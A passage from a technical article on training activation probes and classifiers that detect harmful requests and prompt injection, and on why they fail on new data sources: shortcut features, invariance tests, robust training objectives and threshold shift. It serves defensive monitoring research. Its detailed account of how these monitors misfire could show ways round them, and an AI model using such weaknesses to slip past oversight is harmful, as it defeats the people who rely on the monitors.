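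They also report angles of 72° to 74° for three larger Qwen2.5 models but didn't finish the random splits for them. Larger models have longer activation vectors, and the angle due to noise could be different, so we can't conclude much from those three figures. The transfer results are more informative. On the 3B model, a probe trained on the alarming instructions caught 89% of new alarming ones but only 20% of the harmless-sounding ones. It flagged none of the safe instructions, so a looser threshold might have caught more.

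To compare two sources, a developer would fit a direction in each and measure the angle between the two directions. They would then pool the prompts, repeatedly split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measure the angle again for each split. They should shuffle the harmful and benign prompts separately so that each group keeps its original share of harmful prompts. If the angle between the sources is well above the angles from the random splits, the sources yield different directions. This difference could reflect different topics as easily as different shortcuts, so the developer should also test each direction on the other source.

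### Predicting the source from the features

Another test is to train a classifier on the features to predict which source a prompt came from. Under the null hypothesis, the features contain no information about the source, so the classifier should do no better than always guessing the largest source.

Fomin's classifier identified the source from SAE units with 96.6% accuracy. On raw activations, the accuracy was 89.1% at layer 31 and 86.4% at layer 27, the layer the SAE takes as input. The SAE has 32 times as many units as the activations have dimensions, which may make the sources easier to separate with a linear classifier, even though the units contain no more information than the activations they come from.

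Part of this accuracy could come from harmfulness itself, because many of the sources contain only one class. But someone who knew only each prompt's label, and always guessed the largest source with that label, would be right about 23% of the time, which leaves most of the 96.6% unexplained. A cleaner test is to train the classifier separately on harmful prompts and on benign prompts. If it still predicts the source better than chance, the features differ between sources even among prompts with the same label.

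A high score shows that a detector has the opportunity to use shortcuts, but not that it uses them. Our SAE unit illustrates this. With equal numbers of prompts from the two sources, the best possible guesses are right this often:

| Sources to tell apart | Using the unit | Using the unit and the label |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 62% | 70% |
| A and C | 70% | 70% |

The unit separates sources A and C better than it separates A and B, but its relation to the label is the same in A and C. Heinze-Deml and colleagues test whether the relation between features and label differs across sources by predicting the source first from the features alone, then from the features and the label. If adding the label improves the predictions, the relation has changed.

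Fomin has some evidence that his probe uses source information. He found the 16 directions in the 4,096-dimensional raw activations that best identify the source. About 9.2% of the probe's weight lay within them, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions.

Removing the directions that identify a source lowered average accuracy on held-out sources by 1.75 points, while removing random directions barely changed it. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent, although both consist of hidden instructions. The removed directions evidently also carry information about attacks. Low accuracy at predicting the source is therefore a poor target when selecting features, because a developer could reach it by discarding features that detect harm.

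### Why passing a test isn't proof

A test may fail to reject invariance simply because it has too little data. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between their probe and a language-model judge, but say this doesn't make the two equivalent. For invariance, the main limit is often the number of sources. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) emphasises that the tests apply only to the sources in the data, and that their power to reject invariance depends on which sources those are.

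Suppose a feature's true d varies from source to source along a normal curve, and each measured d has a standard error of 0.15, as it would with 100 prompts per class and d near 1. Cochran's Q would detect the variation this often:

| Number of sources | Standard deviation of true d: 0.15 | Standard deviation of true d: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 55% |
| 6 | 35% | 82% |
| 17 | 66% | 99% |

With three sources, the test misses the larger variation almost half the time.

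If all 4,096 features in a layer were truly invariant, testing each one at the 5% level would reject about 205 of them by chance. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests and raises the critical value for Q from 5.99 to 22.6. This also makes it easier for features that vary to pass. A feature with d values of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.7 has a Q of about 16, so it fails the ordinary test but passes the corrected one. The correction is therefore appropriate when a developer wants to claim that particular features vary, but not when they treat every feature that passes as invariant.

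The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the true difference in d between two sources is larger than a margin. The developer sets this margin to the largest difference they would accept. A margin of 0.3 would allow d to fall from 1 to 0.7 and the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.69. The developer can conclude that the sources are equivalent at the 5% level only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

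F1 fails this test with 100 prompts per class. Its d is 0.9 in source 2 and 1.1 in source 3, a difference of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.21. The interval runs from −0.15 to 0.55. If the values of d stayed the same, the interval would fit inside the margin with about 1,250 prompts per class. At that size, Q would be about 11, large enough to reject the hypothesis that d is identical in every source. Both results would be correct, because the differences would be real but too small to matter.

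### Estimating separation in a new source

Even an equivalence test covers only the sources that the developer already has. A prediction interval estimates the range in which d will fall in the next one. If the developer has k sources, the usual 95% interval is

d̄ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where d̄ is the average d, SE is its standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of the true d between sources, after removing sampling noise. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom and allows for the difficulty of estimating τ from few sources. These are the intervals for a feature with an average d of 1 and an estimated τ of 0.3, again with 100 prompts per class:

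| Number of sources | t | 95% prediction interval for d |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | −3.5 to 5.5 |
| 4 | 4.3 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| 17 | 2.1 | 0.3 to 1.7 |

With three sources, the interval is useless because it includes perfect separation in either direction. Some statisticians use k − 1 degrees of freedom, which lowers the multiplier to 4.3, but the interval would still run from about −0.5 to 2.5. Going from three sources to six narrows the interval far more than going from ten to 17. Even with 17 sources, the AUROC in a new source could be from about 0.60 to 0.88. Most of that width comes from τ, which more sources won't reduce, so only a feature whose AUROC varies less between sources would give a much narrower range.

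F1 is an example of how little we can conclude from three sources. Its values of d differ by less than sampling noise alone would produce, so its estimated τ is 0. But its interval runs from −0.1 to 2.1, so these data can't rule out a new source where F1 fails completely.

The same calculation works for a whole detector. The accuracy of Fomin's Llama-3.1-8B probe averages 80.6% over the 17 held-out sources, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. A rough 95% interval for an 18th source runs from about 45% to 100%. This assumes that the new source comes from the same population as the others, and closely related sources amount to fewer than 17 independent ones, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

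## Training the detector to rely on invariant features

After scoring and testing the features, a developer can drop the unstable ones, give them less weight, remove directions that identify the source, or change the training loss. In the most direct test on prompts, Fomin tried seven standard fixes, and none raised accuracy on held-out sources by one point or more. Using pairs of inputs that differ only in style looks more promising, although the best evidence for it comes from images.

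### Dropping features or shrinking their weights

The earlier example had a content feature A, with d = 1 in every source, and a phrasing feature B, with d values of 2.5, 0 and −1. These are the AUROCs for three different weights on B, when the weight on A is 1:

| Weight on B | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (ordinary training on source 1) | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
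| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Dropping B gives the best worst-case result but lowers AUROC in source 1 by 21 points. If most real traffic resembles source 1, that loss outweighs the gain. Giving B a small weight keeps most of its benefit in source 1 and limits the damage elsewhere.

A developer can shrink weights selectively by multiplying each feature by a stability score between 0 and 1 before fitting a probe with the usual penalty on squared weights. A feature with a score of 0.2 then needs a weight five times as large to have the same effect, so its penalty is 25 times as large. The total loss grows with the number of prompts, so the developer has to strengthen the penalty for larger datasets to keep it effective. The stability scores depend on the labels, so the developer has to compute them separately for each LODO round.

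### Three objectives that compare sources

Instead of scoring features first, a developer can change the training objective so that it takes account of differences between sources. Let R_e be the detector's average loss on source e. If the sources are equally large, ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the mean of R_e. Three alternatives are:

- **group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO)**, which minimises the largest R_e;
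- **V-REx**, which minimises mean(R_e) + β × variance(R_e);
- **IRMv1**, which minimises the mean of R_e + λ × (dR_e/dw)², where w multiplies the detector's score and the slope is taken at w = 1.

V-REx comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). Malarkkan and colleagues use the same formula to select sets of features.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes looking for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every source. That search is too hard to carry out exactly, so IRMv1 approximates it by checking whether scaling all the scores up or down would reduce the loss in any source. If it would, the slope of the loss with respect to the scale isn't zero, and the detector isn't optimal for that source.

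All three need to know which source each training prompt came from, but none needs data from the new source.

Suppose a developer has two yes-or-no features and two training sources. The content feature matches the label on 75% of prompts in every source. The phrasing feature matches it on 90% of prompts in source 1 and 80% in source 2, but only 10% in a new source 3. If the features are independent within each class, these are the results for the detector that ordinary training produces and for one that uses content alone:

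| | Both features | Content only |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in source 1 | 0.286 | 0.562 |
| Loss in source 2 | 0.423 | 0.562 |
| Mean loss | 0.354 | 0.562 |
| Variance of the loss | 0.0047 | 0 |
| Squared slope (IRMv1) | 0.0033 | 0 |
| Accuracy in source 3 | 10% | 75% |

Group DRO would select the wrong detector here, because the phrasing feature helps even in the worse of the two training sources. Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the training sources, but source 3 isn't one. V-REx scores the content detector higher only if β is above about 44, and IRMv1 only if λ is above about 62. V-REx could also select a detector between the two, with a weight on phrasing that shrinks towards zero as β grows but never quite reaches it.

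The content detector has a higher training loss on both sources, so the developer must accept worse results on familiar data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports the same trade-off on ColoredMNIST, where a digit's colour predicts the training labels better than its shape does.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that such methods may perform poorly because of this extra loss, and proposes minimising the penalty only among models with optimal training loss. That rule would exclude the content detector in the example above. The rule can help only when several detectors fit the training data equally well, which is more likely with many features and few prompts.

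### When these objectives fail

Group DRO has little effect if the detector can fit every training prompt. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out that a model with almost no average loss also has almost no loss in its worst group, which leaves group DRO nothing to improve. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can usually fit any labelling of up to 4,097 prompts, so it can easily fit every training prompt when the sources are small. They found that group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks when they penalized large weights more strongly or stopped training early.

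V-REx fails when some sources are inherently harder than others, for example because their labels are debatable. Suppose one detector has losses of 0.1 and 0.6 in two sources, and another has 0.6 in both. At β = 10, the first has an objective of 0.35 + 10 × 0.0625 = 0.975 and the second has 0.6. The second detector therefore scores better under V-REx, although it is worse in the first source and no better in the other. IRMv1 has an advantage here because the slope it penalizes can be zero even in a noisy source.

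IRMv1 has a problem with single-class sources. If every prompt in a source is harmful and the detector gives all of them positive scores, larger scores always reduce the loss, so the slope is never exactly zero. The developer should pair such sources with benign prompts before using IRMv1.

V-REx and IRMv1 also need enough sources. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data with some features whose relation to the label is fixed and others, with d_e dimensions in total, whose relation to the label varies between sources. If the observed data are a linear function of these features and each source supplies unlimited data, exact invariant risk minimisation finds the best invariant classifier when there are more than d_e sources. With d_e sources or fewer, it relies on features that aren't invariant.

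Several shortcuts can combine into a feature that looks invariant. Suppose phrasing has d = 2 in source 1 and 0 in source 2, while length has d = 0 in source 1 and 2 in source 2. If they are independent with variance 1 in each class, their sum has d = 1.41 and an AUROC of 0.84 in both sources. The loss and the best classifier are also the same in both, so the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties are zero. The sum also separates the classes better than an invariant feature with d = 1. But in a third source where phrasing has d = 0 and length has d = −1, the AUROC of the sum is 0.31. Adding that source to the training data would show that the sum is not invariant, because no combination of the two shortcuts has the same d in all three sources.

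By this rule, 17 sources are enough only if the shortcuts vary along at most 16 dimensions. Nobody knows how many dimensions they vary along in prompts, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that in complex data the number is far larger than the number of sources. In the original IRM paper's experiments, by contrast, two sources were often enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a non-linear detector can match the best invariant detector on the training sources and still behave like an ordinary detector on sources that differ enough from them. Their results extend to similar objectives, including V-REx.

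IRMv1 has a further weakness. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that in every source

(dR_e/dw)² ≤ 2L × total training loss

where L limits how quickly the slope changes with w. A detector that gets a very low training loss from shortcuts therefore also gets a very small penalty. If the phrasing feature in our example matched the label on 99.9% and 99.7% of prompts in the two training sources, λ would have to be above about 17,000, instead of 62, before IRMv1 rated the content detector higher. This is likely to matter for harmful-request detectors, because probes often separate their training sources almost perfectly.

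Yoshida and Slavakis modify the penalty to give more weight to the source where the penalty is largest, or to its variance across sources. They report consistent improvements over other IRM methods on synthetic data and images. But a modified penalty still can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well in all the training sources.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical linear form of IRM can miss simple invariances and do worse on new sources than ordinary training, even with unlimited data. Limited samples make the problem worse.

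### Results on other tasks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020; published at ICLR 2021) tested nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best published results. The comparison is several years old and didn't involve probes on language models, but ordinary training is still the baseline a new method has to beat.

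More recent results suggest that the best objective depends on the data. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, trained classifiers on the frozen features of an image model, much as a probe uses the frozen activations of a language model. In their version of ColoredMNIST, the relation between colour and label reverses in the test data. In Waterbirds, the background of a photo usually matches the type of bird, and the score is the accuracy in the worst group. The average accuracies over ten runs were:

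| Objective | ColoredMNIST | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Group DRO | 30.9% | 79.8% |
| V-REx | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| IRMv1 | 59.9% | 47.8% |

The objectives that worked best on the digits did worse on the birds than ordinary training did. Group DRO did well on Waterbirds using four predefined groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. A developer could define similar groups for prompts, such as harmful questions and benign commands, but only for shortcuts they already know about.

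The closest test on language-model activations was for a different task, detecting whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, trained a detector with an IRM penalty and a domain-adversarial penalty. Its overall robustness score was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline trained once. But combining four training runs of an ordinary detector gave 0.71, and the difference from SIFT wasn't statistically significant when both methods gave verdicts on the same share of cases. SIFT also gave no verdict on 51% of cases. Over 80% of the instability they measured came from random variation between runs, so averaging was effective and took less compute. Averaging would help less with a logistic regression, which gives nearly the same result each time it is trained on the same prompts.

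### Seven interventions on prompts

Fomin didn't test group DRO, V-REx or IRMv1. He tested seven other standard fixes with LODO, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B:

| Intervention | Change on held-out sources (points) |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 source-identifying directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by 1/(source size) | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1/√(source size) | −0.5 |
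| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Setting 22 shortcut SAE units to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap between cross-validation and LODO on Llama. The gap is in AUROC, while the changes seem to be in accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the gap each method closed. The changes are all small, though, and Fomin describes his tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive.

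**Domain-adversarial training** adds a second classifier that predicts the data source from the detector's internal representation. Training adjusts the representation to improve the harm classifier's predictions and worsen the source classifier's. In Fomin's tests, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but the gain wasn't reliable. Accuracy rose by 13 points on BIPIA and fell by 9 on Mosscap, and Fomin found no settings that both improved the average and gave stable results across random seeds.

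The method is poorly suited to these sources. If it fully succeeded, the representation would have the same distribution in every source, so the detector would flag the same share of prompts in AdvBench, which is all harmful, as in Dolly, which is all benign. When each source has only one class, hiding the source also hides the label. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* raises the same objection to the method for any case where the share of each class differs between sources.

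The reweightings change how much each source counts. HarmBench has 400 prompts and BIPIA has 15,000, so weighting each prompt by 1/(source size) makes one HarmBench prompt count as much as 37.5 BIPIA prompts. But if overall accuracy is still an average weighted by source size, as in Fomin's main results, a gain on HarmBench would barely affect it. Someone who mainly wants to catch direct harmful requests would need the results for each source to judge these methods.

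**Class balancing** had almost no effect because Fomin's standard probe already balances the classes.

Zeroing the shortcut units was the only change that consistently helped, though the measured gain of 0.7 points may be slightly too high. Fomin identified the shortcuts from coefficient retention, which uses all the sources. Unless he repeated that step inside each LODO round, the choice of units to remove depended partly on the held-out source's labels.

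### Why removing 14 units barely mattered

On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts he had found among the 50 SAE units with the largest weights. The mean AUROC on the mixed sources went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by 2.8 points on the deepset source and fell by 2.4 points on Jayavibhav.

He attributes the small change to redundancy: other units carry the same information. Suppose 50 units all respond to one phrasing cue that separates the classes with d = 2.5, and each unit adds independent noise with four times the cue's within-class variance. One unit alone has an AUROC of 0.79, the average of all 50 has 0.956, and the average of the 36 left after removing 14 has 0.953. The ablation lowers the detector's AUROC by only 0.3 points, even though the detector still depends almost entirely on phrasing.

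A small change after ablation therefore doesn't show that the shortcuts were harmless or that they caused the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they caused it. The ablation also left many shortcuts in the probe. About 86 of the top 200 units are shortcuts by the same criterion, so removing 14 leaves about 72 in that group alone. To test whether a cue matters, a developer should remove every unit that responds to it, or the direction those units share, and then retrain the probe.

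### Entangled signals or inadequate sources

Removing directions avoids the problem of redundant units, but it was the intervention that did the most harm. To find the directions, Fomin trained a linear classifier to identify the source from raw activations and took the 16 main directions in its weights. If the columns of U are those directions, written as perpendicular unit vectors, each activation vector h becomes

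h′ = h − UUᵀh

and the harm probe is trained on h′. Removing 16 random directions, in ten separate trials, changed accuracy by only −0.02 ± 0.13 points, so the loss of 1.75 points isn't simply the result of having fewer dimensions.

The 9.2% overlap reported earlier measures how much of the original harm probe's weight vector w lies in the same 16 directions:

overlap = ‖Uᵀw‖² / ‖w‖²

The expected value for random directions is 16/4,096, or 0.39%, about a 24th of what Fomin found. The angle between w and the 16-dimensional subspace is about 72°, compared with 86° for a typical random subspace. The overlap is well above chance, but most of w still lies outside the subspace.

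The share of the detector's score that comes from source information also depends on how much the activations vary along each direction, so it can differ from the 9.2%. If the activations' variance were ten times as large along the 16 directions as along the others, and the directions were uncorrelated, those 16 would account for about half of the variation in the score.

The overlap has two possible explanations. The model may represent harm and style partly along the same directions, in which case no choice of training sources would let a linear method separate them fully. Or the model may represent them separately, but Fomin's sources are not enough to distinguish them. Most of the sources contain only one class, so the source classifier can use the harm direction to distinguish AdvBench from Dolly, and the projection will then delete that direction.

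The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the result, because sources like these would produce an overlap even if the model kept harm and style separate. It also fits Llorente-Saguer's finding that a harm direction can carry over to unseen collections once an obvious punctuation cue is gone. But his prompts were similar in style, and Fomin's gap remained on sources that contain both classes. The model may therefore entangle harm and style to some extent, though Fomin says the overlap doesn't prove that it does.

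A developer could train the source classifier separately on each class, as suggested earlier, and measure the overlap again. If the overlap fell to about 0.4%, single-class sources would be a good explanation for the original 9.2%. If it stayed high, the cause would be less clear, because harmful sources also differ in the type of harm, and a harm probe should respond to that.

### Using pairs to find shortcut directions

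Pairs of prompts can separate style from harm more directly than source labels can. A developer could rewrite both harmful and benign requests as questions, without their final full stops, or in a different tone. Each rewrite has the same label as its original, so the difference between their activations should mostly reflect style. In a matched pair, where one request is harmful and the other isn't, the difference should reflect harm. The rewritten pairs help find directions to remove, but removing the directions found from matched pairs would destroy the signal the detector needs.

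Bai and colleagues call pairs that keep the label the same "invariant pairs" and use them as follows:

1. Compute the difference δ between the two activation vectors in each pair.
2. Average the matrices δδᵀ over all pairs.
3. Take the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions along which the pairs differ most.
4. Remove those directions from every activation vector, using the same projection that Fomin used.
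5. Train the detector on what remains, with any objective.

On ColoredMNIST, 256 pairs showing the same digit in both colours raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 17.0% to 67.9%. On Waterbirds, 240 pairs showing the same bird on different backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%. Using pairs improved the average result for all eight objectives tested. Ordinary training, group DRO, V-REx and IRMv1 all scored between 68% and 70% on ColoredMNIST when pairs were used, so the choice of objective mattered much less than it did without them.

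Fomin's projection lowered accuracy and this one raised it, although both perform the same operation. The data are too different for a direct comparison, but a likely reason is that source labels also carry information about harm, while the two members of an invariant pair have the same harm label by design.

The pairs have to cover every important shortcut. In UrbanCars, a set of car images, both the background and a nearby object are misleading cues. Training on 256 pairs that changed only the background raised accuracy from 45.4% to 88.5% when the background cue was reversed, but lowered it from 76.0% to 68.4% when the object cue was reversed. Removing one shortcut made the classifier rely more on the other. With 128 pairs of each kind, accuracy in the worst group was 71.9%, compared with 56.7% for background pairs alone and 43.8% for object pairs alone. Likewise, rewriting prompts with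 different punctuation won't stop a detector from treating questions as harmful, and could make it do so more.

The rewrites also have to preserve the harm. If a language model softens a dangerous request whenever it makes the tone more polite, the difference between the original and the rewrite will include some harm as well as style, and the projection may remove both. Random errors matter less because they tend to average out. Bai and colleagues show that the damage from them shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, and grows as the noise gets larger relative to the weakest shortcut the pairs are meant to reveal.

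The number of directions to remove, r, is another trade-off, because removing too few leaves some shortcuts and removing too many can delete useful information. Bai and colleagues chose r using validation data that included different colour conditions or group labels, and a developer would need held-out sources to do the same. They didn't test the method on prompts, so it isn't known how well it would work for harmful requests.

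### Losing useful features

Methods that favour invariance can also discard useful features. In *DivIL*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this over-invariance and attribute it to strong penalties and a lack of varied sources. The detector keeps only a subset of the invariant features, which predicts the training labels as well as the full set but does worse on new data.

In an experiment on artificial data with eight invariant features and eight misleading ones, IRMv1 and V-REx made much less use of some invariant features than of others. But nearly any one of the invariant features would have been enough on its own to separate the two classes. Even the noisiest had class means of 10 and −10 and a standard deviation of 5, which gives d = 4 and an AUROC of 0.998. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these methods neglect invariant features, but weak evidence that this hurts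 performance.

The loss in detection would be larger if each feature were only modestly predictive. Nine independent features like A have a combined d of 3 and catch 75% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. If a penalty left only three of them, d would fall to 1.73 and the share caught to 28%, even though all three are perfectly invariant. The detector can also lose features that work for only one type of harm, as it can with selection by smallest d.

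The strength of the penalty therefore matters, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose such settings. The training sources may not provide enough information to choose it. In the example with two yes-or-no features, a detector that uses both is right on 85% of training prompts on average, while the content detector is right on 75%, so ordinary validation would select no penalty. Holding out one of the two sources for validation would also select no penalty, since a detector trained on source 1 is still right on 80% of source 2. The developer would choose the content feature only after validating on a source where the phrasing cue fails.

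## Setting the threshold and checking the detector on new kinds of prompts

A threshold that works on the training sources can flag far too many harmless prompts from a new source, or miss most of the harmful ones, even when the detector still generally scores harmful prompts above harmless ones. Resetting the threshold on real traffic can fix this, but it won't fix a detector that no longer does so.

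### How a threshold fails while the ranking holds

In the earlier example, every value of a feature with d = 2.5 was one standard deviation higher in a new source. AUROC stayed at 0.96, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold rose from 1% to 9.2%, or from 10,000 to about 92,000 false alarms per million benign prompts.

A downward shift is harder to notice. If both classes instead score one standard deviation lower, the false-positive rate falls to 0.04%, but the detector catches 20% of harmful prompts, down from 57%. Users complain less about blocked requests, so the developer may think the detector has improved.

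Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found a large upward shift in the scores of benign prompts in practice. They set the threshold of a probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, to flag 1% of a collection of general instructions. The probe flagged 1.8% of prompts from that collection, 15% of a benign sample from OR-Bench and 26% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts. If the scores are normally distributed, the rise from 1.8% to 26% corresponds to a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations. The probe still separated JailbreakBench's harmful prompts from its benign ones well, with an AUROC of 0.93. The 26% comes from only 100 prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 35%, and some of JailbreakBench's benign labels are debatable.

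They also measured how well their probes told two harmless collections apart. A probe that detected only harm would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test, but the middle-layer probe had 0.79. A probe on an earlier layer had 0.87, but only 0.64 when telling harmful prompts from benign ones, so it was largely detecting topic.

A developer can use this comparison as a cheap check that needs no harmful prompts. Let A be the chance that a random benign prompt from the new source scores above a random one from the collection that set the threshold. For normal scores with equal variance, a threshold set at a 1% false-positive rate will have this rate on the new source:

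new false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − √2 Φ⁻¹(A))

An A of 0.55 gives 1.6%, 0.79 gives 12% and 0.87 gives 23%.

### Choosing the first threshold

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a usable threshold exists. Llorente-Saguer compared four public safety detectors on the same prompts:

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
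| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

Latent Guard is a probe on activations, and the others are separate classifiers. For an AUROC of 0.939, the normal formula predicts that ShieldGemma would catch about 44% of harmful prompts, but it caught only 30%, probably because a few harmless prompts get very high scores. These are best-case figures because Llorente-Saguer set each threshold on the same prompts used for evaluation.

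The evaluation had 750 benign prompts, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the seven or eight that score highest. With 10,000 benign prompts, the standard error of a 1% rate is 0.1 percentage points. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 prompts would produce only about ten false positives, so the estimate could easily be off by half. Zero false positives in 250 benign prompts is still compatible with a true rate of 1.5%.

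The threshold should also be set on prompts that the probe wasn't trained on. Tsatsos trained probes on all 450 XSTest prompts, then set thresholds that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At the default threshold, an estimated probability of one half, they caught 59% to 81%. Tsatsos attributes the drop to lower scores on OR-Bench. If the thresholds came from training scores, overfitting may explain much of the drop. A probe with thousands of weights can place 450 training prompts far from its decision boundary, and a threshold based on their scores will then be too strict for new prompts.

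The developer also has to decide how many missed attacks are worth one false alarm. For their cyber-misuse probes, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates on their validation sets:

average error = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on legitimate security questions. A one-percentage-point rise in false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as a ten-point rise in missed attacks. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and occasionally flagging a legitimate security question was acceptable.

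After fixing the threshold, the developer can test the detector on each new kind of prompt and report both error rates. Adjusting the threshold for each test set would hide the failures these tests are meant to find.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Ordinary instructions are too easy a test of false alarms. In Tsatsos's tests, four probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts, but at most 3% of Alpaca's ordinary instructions at the same default threshold. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss most of the toxic prompts. The best of the four had an AUROC of 0.84 between OR-Bench's toxic and harmless prompts. If its scores for both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, it would catch only about 18% of the toxic prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

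It also matters who wrote the harmless prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, and a word-frequency classifier to detect prompt injection from the text instead of a model's activations. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test prompts but flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections.

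They tried every threshold, with five training runs for each language model, but none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on those public prompts. Even at the most favourable thresholds, the average false-positive rates were 23% for DeBERTa, 28% for DistilBERT and 24% for the word-frequency classifier.

Adding difficult harmless prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts that Shire and Kim had curated for the benchmark. Many false alarms remained on prompts from public collections, even with more of the same training prompts. Shire and Kim didn't test whether training on harmless prompts from those collections would help. A developer who adds difficult harmless prompts to the training data should therefore test on harmless prompts that someone else wrote.

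DeBERTa's best threshold on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across training runs. This can happen when the validation data is too easy. If a detector separates the validation prompts almost perfectly, nearly any threshold gives the same F1, so the one selected depends on chance and isn't reliable.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs test whether the detector responds to the requested action or only to the topic. One request might ask for help analysing malware during an authorised investigation, and the other for help adapting it for an attack. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Dominik Schwarz tested probes on 450 such pairs in four separate sets. Language models drafted the requests, and he reviewed and labelled every pair by hand.

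For each of five models, he fitted a direction on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. He set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench prompts. These are the results on the main set of 70 pairs. The first column shows the AUROC for new AdvBench prompts against XSTest's safe prompts:

| Model | AUROC, AdvBench and XSTest | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
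| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. A developer who checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have thought these detectors were excellent.

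Within a pair, the harmful request usually still scored higher, in 83% of pairs on Llama and 89% to 93% on the other models. On Llama, this is much better than the AUROC of 0.70, because comparing partners cancels out the effect of their shared topic. If the scores are normal and the two requests in a pair have a correlation of r, the share of correctly ordered pairs is

Φ(d/√(2(1 − r)))

On Llama, an AUROC of 0.701 gives d ≈ 0.75. With 83% of pairs in the right order, r is then about 0.7, so about 70% of the variation in scores within each class comes from whatever the partners share, such as topic and phrasing. A deployed detector can't correct for this because it receives each request without its partner.

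Schwarz then reset the threshold using some of the matched pairs and tested it on others, keeping both requests in a pair on the same side of the split. The average of the two error rates was 0.37 to 0.50 with the original thresholds and 0.23 to 0.33 with the new ones, where guessing gives 0.50. Adjusting the threshold further wouldn't help much, because the remaining errors come from how the detector ranks the requests. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest possible average error is Φ(−d/2), which is 0.35 for Llama and 0.22 for Qwen 2.5 32B. The measured values were 0.33 and 0.23.

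Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network, trained on the same data, had the opposite problem. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

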